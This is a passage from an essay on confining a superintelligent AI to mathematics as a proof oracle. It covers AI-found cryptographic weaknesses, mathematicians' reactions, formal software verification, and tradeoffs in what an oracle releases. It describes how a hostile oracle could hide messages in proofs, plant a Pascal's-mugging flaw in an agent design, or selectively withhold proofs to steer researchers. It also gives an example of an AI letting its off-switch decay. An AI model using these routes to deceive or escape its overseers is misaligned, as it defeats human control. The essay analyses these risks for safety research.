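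A panel of cryptographers called the attack "galactic", a term for a method that is faster in theory but needs far too much computation to run. Even against the weakest version of the standards, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) operations. For comparison, the universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The panel expected researchers to reduce the computation required but did not know whether the attack could ever become practical. Anthropic also released Lean proofs, but Lean cannot check whether the formal statements match the papers. Only AI models had made that comparison, and no person had yet checked it.

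On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced findings that may be more serious. While testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the schemes, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, were unrelated to the lattice papers, and did not affect NIST's new standards.

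Outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses are, but the companies' behaviour gives some indication. They had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. They probably would not have done this for a galactic algorithm. Models that are still far from omniscient have apparently changed the security plans of two large companies, so it is hard to maintain that a superhuman prover's theorems would affect only mathematics.

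### Answers that are dangerous to know

Some people worry about much worse answers. In an online discussion of pure theorem provers, one participant imagined people asking about the great unsolved problems of physics, such as how gravity fits with quantum mechanics. In this scenario, the answers would make it easy to build weapons that turn matter into energy, and everyone would die soon afterwards.

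This scenario would require more from a prover than breaking a cipher would. A prover can work out the consequences of a physical theory, but finding out which theory is true takes experiments. People would have to supply a correct theory before they could learn anything about weapons from the prover. A cipher is already a mathematical object, so the prover needs no facts about nature to break it.

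The usual reply to such worries is that whoever chooses the questions controls the risk, because a prover that only answers questions will not break a cipher unless somebody asks it to. On this view, dangerous theorems, like dangerous chemicals, are a problem of misuse, and the remedy is to limit who may ask questions and what they may ask. PrimalShadow, who started the discussion, similarly listed code-breaking as a danger but did not count it as the AI being unfriendly.

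The reply is right about the simplest cases, but it assumes that people can recognise a dangerous question. For example, it seems harmless to ask how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 33 have no factor above 1 in common with 33. The answer is 20, and 33 + 1 − 20 = 14. The two numbers that add up to 14 and multiply to 33 are 3 and 11, the bank's secret primes. The same method works for an RSA key of any size, so answering this counting question is as dangerous as factoring the key. A reviewer would have to know every such connection, including those that nobody has discovered yet.

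A prover that knows nothing about the world could not help with the reviewing. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening their models' safeguards so that the models do not help develop attacks on widely used cryptography. A general model can refuse such a request because it has read about ciphers and banks. A prover trained only on arithmetic could not recognize the request as anything but a large number. Its ignorance would keep it from manipulating people, but also from noticing that they were using it to steal.

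The shortest-paths result is a real case where the question did not determine the kind of answer. An Anthropic employee asked a Claude research model to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. One of them concerned schemes whose security rests on Zero-*k*-Clique. This is the problem of finding *k* points in a network whose connections have weights that add up to zero. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, Claude's task was to verify and improve the schemes. Instead, it found an algorithm that undercuts the assumption they rest on. Claude worked without human input and wrote 16 million tokens in the process.

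The algorithm was too slow to harm anyone, but the person who chose the question wanted stronger cryptography and got an attack. Anyone who asks whether a scheme is secure runs the same risk. A strict proof oracle can only prove the statement it is given or fail, so using one would have prevented this particular surprise, but also the discovery.

### When the system chooses the theorems

The reply is weakest for systems that choose their own theorems, because then nobody has asked the question. Such a system could still produce results with practical uses, since what makes a result useful inside mathematics often makes it useful outside as well. Minimo already invents its own conjectures, and a later version of its training favours theorems that shorten other proofs or are reused in them. In a more powerful system, the same preference would favour finding a fast factoring method, because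 it would make much else in number theory easier. That method could also break encryption that banks use, even if the system was never aiming to do so.

People could still control which results are released, roughly as the two companies did with their findings in December. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose, and limited who could see the details. Chowdhary (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic*, adds that they did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot judge how severe the weaknesses are.

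Such secrecy gives defenders more time, but announcing that a weakness exists encourages other people to look for it, and they may have similar models. The companies acknowledged this when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs." An owner who keeps one prover from answering a question cannot stop somebody else's prover from answering it.

Reviewing everything would also be a lot of work. In October, OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results at once, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that this alarmed some of the world's leading cryptographers. A reviewer would probably notice an explicit attack on RSA, but it would be much harder to spot a lemma that becomes an attack only when combined with two others.

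### Effects on mathematicians

Even a theorem with no practical use changes the lives of the people who were trying to prove it. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which one of them published (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but complained that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

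For the medallists, the real goal is understanding, and a solved problem is a sign of progress towards it. People who solved a famous problem usually had to find new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them. A company that rushes to announce a solution can skip all of this and fail to properly credit the earlier work it used. The medallists feared that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

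More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). But the mathematician Timothy Gowers explained publicly why he had not signed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen thought groups of mathematicians could learn to interpret an AI's work in the same way.

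The shortest-paths result gives Nguyen some support. Alman and Vassilevska Williams rewrote Claude's algorithm so that readers outside their specialty could follow it. Within days, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave a simpler argument with weaker exponents, developed with help from AI agents. This version computes selected entries in a product of two tables of numbers. Each entry is the sum of six smaller products, which it shares with other entries, minus one product of its own. Sharing the six saves work. But Anthropic had approached two leading experts and offered to pay them for their time, and it is hard to see who would do as much for hundreds of results released in one day.

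Meanwhile, many mathematicians have started using AI themselves. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Six percent of the August papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Some of this rise may come from authors becoming more open about using AI. In June the International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which drew attention to how mathematicians use AI. In September Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, went through a week of new papers in two subjects and wrote to authors about their responsibility to report their methods properly (De Bie, *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, 2026). The figures count disclosures, so they do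 not distinguish new AI users from earlier users who have begun to admit it.

A few mathematicians want to refuse AI altogether. *Math after AI* quotes a proposal by the mathematician Weinreich that departments reserve some jobs for people who avoid AI and give more weight to papers written without it. The essay responds that this might suit mathematics as an art, but anyone who cares about applications cannot ignore what AI discovers. For example, an attack on a cryptographic system works even if cryptographers object to using AI to find it.

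A confined prover would make the medallists' complaint more pressing. The strictest design, which releases only the checker's verdict, would produce the bare true-or-false answers they object to, with no ideas to study. Releasing the whole proof would give mathematicians something to learn from, but a hostile AI could then use the proof to send them a message.

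## What a mathematics-only system would be useful for

The medallists value mathematics for the understanding it brings, but people who propose confining a superintelligence to mathematics mainly want a safer world. A prover could settle every famous conjecture without making the world much safer. In the dialogue about the Zermelo–Fraenkel oracle, Alice's final design releases only a verdict on theorems people chose beforehand. Bob grants that this design might be safe but argues that it would not help.

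### Bob's objection

Bob mainly fears that somebody will build a hostile superintelligence. A genie, his word for an AI that acts in the world, might build its own nanotechnology and prevent this, at least for a while. An oracle could prevent it only by telling people how to build a genie, which would bring back the genie's dangers. Bob therefore thinks a restriction is worthwhile only if it adds enough safety to make up for what the AI can no longer do.

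Suppose a genie has a 50 percent chance of ending the danger and a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, while an oracle is perfectly safe but has only a 1 percent chance of ending the danger. If a rival is certain to release a hostile AI next year, people have a 50 percent chance of survival with the genie and 1 percent with the oracle. If no rival is close, the oracle is the better choice, because people can still try something else if it fails. So Bob's argument is much stronger if time is short.

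Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and says the oracle could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob agrees that some fields would be decades ahead if they had always had such an oracle. He expects that his own field, the mathematics of safe AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would be ahead by only a week or a month, because researchers there spend most of their time thinking up the theorems. Once they know exactly which theorem they want, they almost always know whether it is true. When they don't, the uncertainty lasts perhaps seven days.

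One of that field's problems shows why. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it is considering building an improved version of itself that follows the same rule. To approve the plan, it has to trust the new version's proofs, so it tries to prove that anything the new version proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a consistent system cannot prove this about its own proofs in general, only for statements it can already prove. Researchers had this decades-old theorem without an oracle's help, but they still needed a different definition of trust, one that an AI could satisfy and that would keep people safe.

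An agent that could approve an endless line of such successors is called a tiling agent. Alice's last idea is to let the oracle suggest what a tiling agent might look like, along with theorems about it. Bob objects that this would give the oracle a rich output channel and many ways to influence how people design AI. The oracle might hide a deadly decision-theory trick in its suggestion, such as a weakness to Pascal's mugging, in which someone makes an absurdly large threat.

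Suppose an agent always minimizes the expected number of deaths. A stranger threatens to kill 10³⁰ people unless it obeys. The agent puts the chance that the threat is real at one in 10²⁰, but 10³⁰ deaths at that probability is an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive, so it obeys. A hostile oracle could propose this design with a valid proof that the agent always minimizes expected deaths, yet anyone who knew about the weakness could control every machine built to that design.

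### Helping to align other systems

Kumar and Garrabrant were also unsure what an AI without human models would be good for. Of the 11 proposals Hubinger compares, STEM AI, which would think only about technical problems, is the only one that cannot do alignment work. Aligning another AI with people requires thinking about people, and STEM AI's safety comes from not doing so.

STEM AI could still be extremely valuable. Hubinger suggested that progress in protein folding or nanotechnology could cure major illnesses and bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. The owners of a STEM AI might gain enough of a lead to invest heavily in aligning more general systems. But the same technology could make powerful AI much easier to build without making it any easier to align, which would put people in more danger. The owners could concentrate on technology that might help with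 alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). Hubinger thought it quite unclear whether this would work.

A system that knew only mathematics would be less useful, because nobody can derive the behaviour of proteins from the axioms of set theory. Hubinger's conclusion is slightly too strong for such a system, though. A proof that some kind of agent can safely trust its successors would involve no facts about people, just as Löb's theorem doesn't, and it would help with alignment even though it would not establish what people want. But such a proof belongs to the mathematics of agents, which may be both the branch most relevant to safety and the most dangerous one to teach. Shah thought a careful developer should probably withhold that branch.

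### Proving as one step in a loop

Kosoy thought that proof assistants could speed up agent foundations research enough that they might decide whether the field succeeds. They would also become more helpful as AI grew more powerful, when people would most need the help. Kosoy accepted that much of the research is a search for the right definitions. But researchers have to prove what follows from a definition before they know whether it is the right one.

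Suppose researchers want to define an AI that will not resist being switched off. Their first attempt gives the AI 10 points for finishing its job, or 10 points if somebody switches it off before then. A prover could confirm that this AI gains nothing by disabling the switch. Now suppose the AI loses 1 point for keeping the switch in working order. It gets 9 points if it maintains the switch and 10 if it doesn't, so it lets the switch rust. The researchers then have to change the definition and check it again. A fast prover would help with each revision, but somebody would still have to think of asking about maintenance.

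How much time this saves researchers depends on what share of their time they spend on proofs. If they spend half, a prover that answers instantly can at most double their speed. If they spend 1 percent, it saves them less than four days a year. Bob's estimate implies something like the lower figure, since a month gained over ten years is less than 1 percent. One participant in Kosoy's discussion similarly said that faster proofs help only until something else holds up the work.

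Bob may still be underestimating the benefit, because he assumes that researchers would keep working the same way. People who need weeks for each proof will test only their most promising definitions. If they could get answers in minutes, they could test hundreds, including ones they would otherwise have skipped.

### Systems that suggest what to prove

Other people hope for a system that does more than prove theorems. In an online discussion of an early theorem prover, one participant had some hope that it would produce the mathematics needed for alignment before it became a general AI. A critic replied that the hard part is deciding what the mathematics should be about, which a proof assistant can't help with.

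The critic also doubted that such a system would be safe, because of the Curry–Howard correspondence between proofs and programs. In Lean, for instance, a proof that every number has a larger prime can be a program that takes a number and returns a larger prime. A machine that is good at finding proofs is therefore writing programs of a kind, and an AI is a program. The first participant answered that writing an AI is not the same as running it.

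This participant wanted the system only to produce ideas about agents, not to design an AI. People might find these ideas as inspiring as hearing Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician, talk in his sleep. A prover already has to invent lemmas, and a conjecture is a lemma for a theorem that nobody has thought of yet. Perhaps a system that had invented enough lemmas could learn to invent conjectures and then definitions, as some people do.

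One idea on the participant's wish list was an AI design that tolerates small mistakes. Suppose an AI always carries out the plan with the highest score, and it gives a good plan 100 points and a terrible one 99.9. If an error adds 0.2 points to the terrible plan, the AI will carry out that plan instead. In a more tolerant design, a small error in the scores would cause only a small change in behaviour. This property is easy to describe in English, but it is much harder to find a precise version that a useful AI could satisfy.

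Machines have made some progress towards such contributions, including Minimo's elementary conjectures and Claude's chain of theta lifts for the Riemann hypothesis. But Claude was working towards a theorem people had already stated. Inventing a good definition of trust is harder to practise, because no checker can test whether a definition captures what people meant.

Another forum proposal, which its proposer described in 2023 as held together by "duct tape and hope", divides the work between two systems. A prover learns only formal set theory, and a language model learns to send it questions while reading ordinary papers. People would first test the pair by asking for a paper on logical induction, a method of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. If the pair had not seen the human researchers' paper on the subject but could match it, people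 would ask for further insights about agents, then scrap both systems and use what they had learned to build a safer AI.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter worried much more about the language model than about the prover. Because nobody had solved alignment by 2023, a model that predicts text would predict a flawed paper. People might get around this by asking for a textbook from 2045, but the model might then predict that AIs would be the most likely authors by that time, and generate what a hostile one would write. The proposer replied that a model trained on no real documents from the future would probably treat the request as fiction.

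Models trained with reinforcement learning no longer need this sort of pretence to attempt an open problem. But the commenter's broader concern still applies. The proposal confines the prover to mathematics and leaves the choice of theorems to a system trained on text about every subject.

### Proofs about software and hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro avoid much of Bob's objection by asking for different theorems. In *Provably safe systems*, they propose using AI to discover useful methods and turn them into ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets a stated requirement. This is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. People would then run the programs instead of the neural networks that helped find them, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider networks too messy to verify easily.

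Here is a tiny example for an imaginary pump that gives patients a drug:

```lean
def dose (request : Nat) : Nat := min request 10

theorem dose_safe : ∀ r, dose r ≤ 10 := by
  intro r
  exact Nat.min_le_right r 10
```

The program gives the amount requested or 10 units, whichever is smaller. The symbol `∀` means "for every", so the theorem is that no request, however large, produces a dose above 10. In the proof, `intro r` takes an arbitrary request, and the last line uses a library fact that the smaller of two numbers is never more than the second. If the pump runs only programs that come with such a proof, the hospital does not have to trust whoever wrote them.

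Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this rule to all kinds of dangerous machines. A terrorist who wanted to release an engineered virus might need an AI to design it, a laboratory machine to make the DNA and drones to spread it. Under their scheme, none of these would operate without a proof that the action was safe. They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to AI chips and the factories that make them. They compare this to drug regulation, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically.

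They want people to keep control of the requirements, with AI helping to make sure nothing is missing. They recognise that nobody can yet turn "don't drive humanity extinct" into a formal statement, so they begin with simpler requirements, such as preventing anyone from getting into a computer without valid credentials. The laboratory machine would be much harder, because a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless needs a formal description of what harms people, and a mistake in that description would make the proof worthless.

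### What AI has verified so far

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI could prove existing programs correct in 96 percent of test cases, up from 68 percent a year earlier. When the AI also had to write the program, a task Tegmark calls vericoding, it succeeded in 82 percent of cases in Dafny, a language that automates part of the proof, but only 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean.

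Much larger results followed in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try billions of inputs, while the proofs cover every possible input under 64 MB, and the number of those inputs has over 150 million digits.

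EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the guarantee:

| What Claude proved | What the proofs leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check | Other ways of using the libraries, and other kinds of bug |
| This holds for every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
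| Each program runs as a single thread, with all its code in one file | Programs that run several threads or load code as they go |
| The computer behaves like a formal model of a RISC-V processor running Linux | Real hardware that behaves differently |

The work took a few weeks, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the results. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was a flaw in libexpat, a common library for reading structured text files, that let certain inputs overrun the memory set aside for them. OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. Claude could not verify some programs, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the statements it failed to prove.

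*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) gave the full account of Google DeepMind's work on Signal, which Tegmark's group was also trying to verify. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, but people have to carefully read and trust only about 26,000 lines, which describe the security requirements and the processor, because Lean's kernel checks the rest.

Verified software is probably the best answer so far to the objection that a contained prover would be useless. If a proof rules out a bug, an AI can't use that bug to break into a computer, and thieves can't use it to steal a powerful model. Verified software would also help contain the AI itself. The owner of a strict oracle could get much of this benefit from a one-bit answer, since a hospital, for example, needs to know only whether its pump's program meets the requirement.

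However, the models that did this work were not confined to mathematics. Even a specialised prover would need an exact description of a real processor and operating system to verify programs that run on them. That description would give the prover much of the information it would need to attack its own computer, which the developer may have hoped to withhold.

### Deciding what to require

Now that proofs are easier to produce, Bob's complaint has also reached software engineering. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that the bottleneck has moved from proving to choosing the right requirements and models. They work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if people need experts for this, but the point is easy to confirm. If the pump's program always gave a dose of 0, it would still satisfy `dose_safe`, but the patient would get no medicine.

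Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes the same argument about TLA+, a language for checking the designs of complex systems. Engineers have to state a property before they can verify it. For example, they might require that no more than one traffic light is green at a time. Lights that stay red forever satisfy this rule, so engineers also have to require that each light eventually turns green. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but has little confidence in the label "formally verified", because people use it for many different things.

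Some software requirements apply to nearly every program, such as not crashing. The libraries already had tests for that, so Claude could get 239 useful statements without anyone inventing a new theory. Nobody has an equally general statement of what it means for an AI to be safe.

### Has an AI-proved theorem advanced safety theory?

OpenAI's October release shows how much a prover can do when given many problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the manuscripts report solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) says the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, so it reported progress on roughly one in eleven.

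OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step and everything that depended on it.

No AI is known to have proved a theorem that advanced the theory of AI safety, meaning how researchers understand goals, trust and control in AI systems. Some of the 722 manuscripts may still contain a lemma that turns out to matter, and proofs about software have made particular programs more secure. Bob predicted that a proof oracle would advance some fields by decades but his own very little, and so far 2026 looks much like that.

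The evidence is weaker than it looks because AI companies have mostly aimed their models at famous problems. Nobody has reported a comparable effort on agent foundations, with thousands of AI agents and months of help from the field's researchers. Even so, it would be hard to assemble 4,000 precise open questions about safe AI, because researchers haven't been collecting them for centuries as mathematicians have.

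Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". People still have to understand the results and decide which matter. Safety researchers would have to do the same with any theorems they received, and may have less time.

### How much to let out

Even a complete formal proof may not explain much. Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take five months. Mathematicians understand why the theorem is true because Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995 that was written for people.

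An AI that writes such an explanation needs some idea of what its readers know and what will convince them. The owner of a prover therefore has to choose how much of the benefit to give up:

| What the system releases | What people gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only a verdict on a statement they chose | Confidence that the statement is true, which may be enough to approve a program | The system withholds proofs selectively, or people use the answer to do harm |
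| A formal proof of a statement they chose | Lemmas they can reuse, and a proof that other checkers can confirm | The choice of proof carries a hidden message |
| A proof with an explanation for people | Understanding, and ideas for better definitions | The system learns about its readers and persuades them of things nobody has proved |
| Theorems and definitions of its own choosing | Help with the hardest part of safety research | People build AI from a design with a hidden weakness |

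Every option still allows harmful uses, as the attacks on cryptography show. The last option is the most useful to safety researchers, but it is the one Bob considered too dangerous to allow.

Researchers could get some of the same help while releasing only the oracle's verdicts. They could write a thousand candidate definitions themselves, or generate them with an ordinary program, and ask the oracle whether each one has the properties they want. The oracle could not add its own design to the list, but it could withhold its proofs for every candidate except the one it preferred, and the researchers would think only that one had passed.
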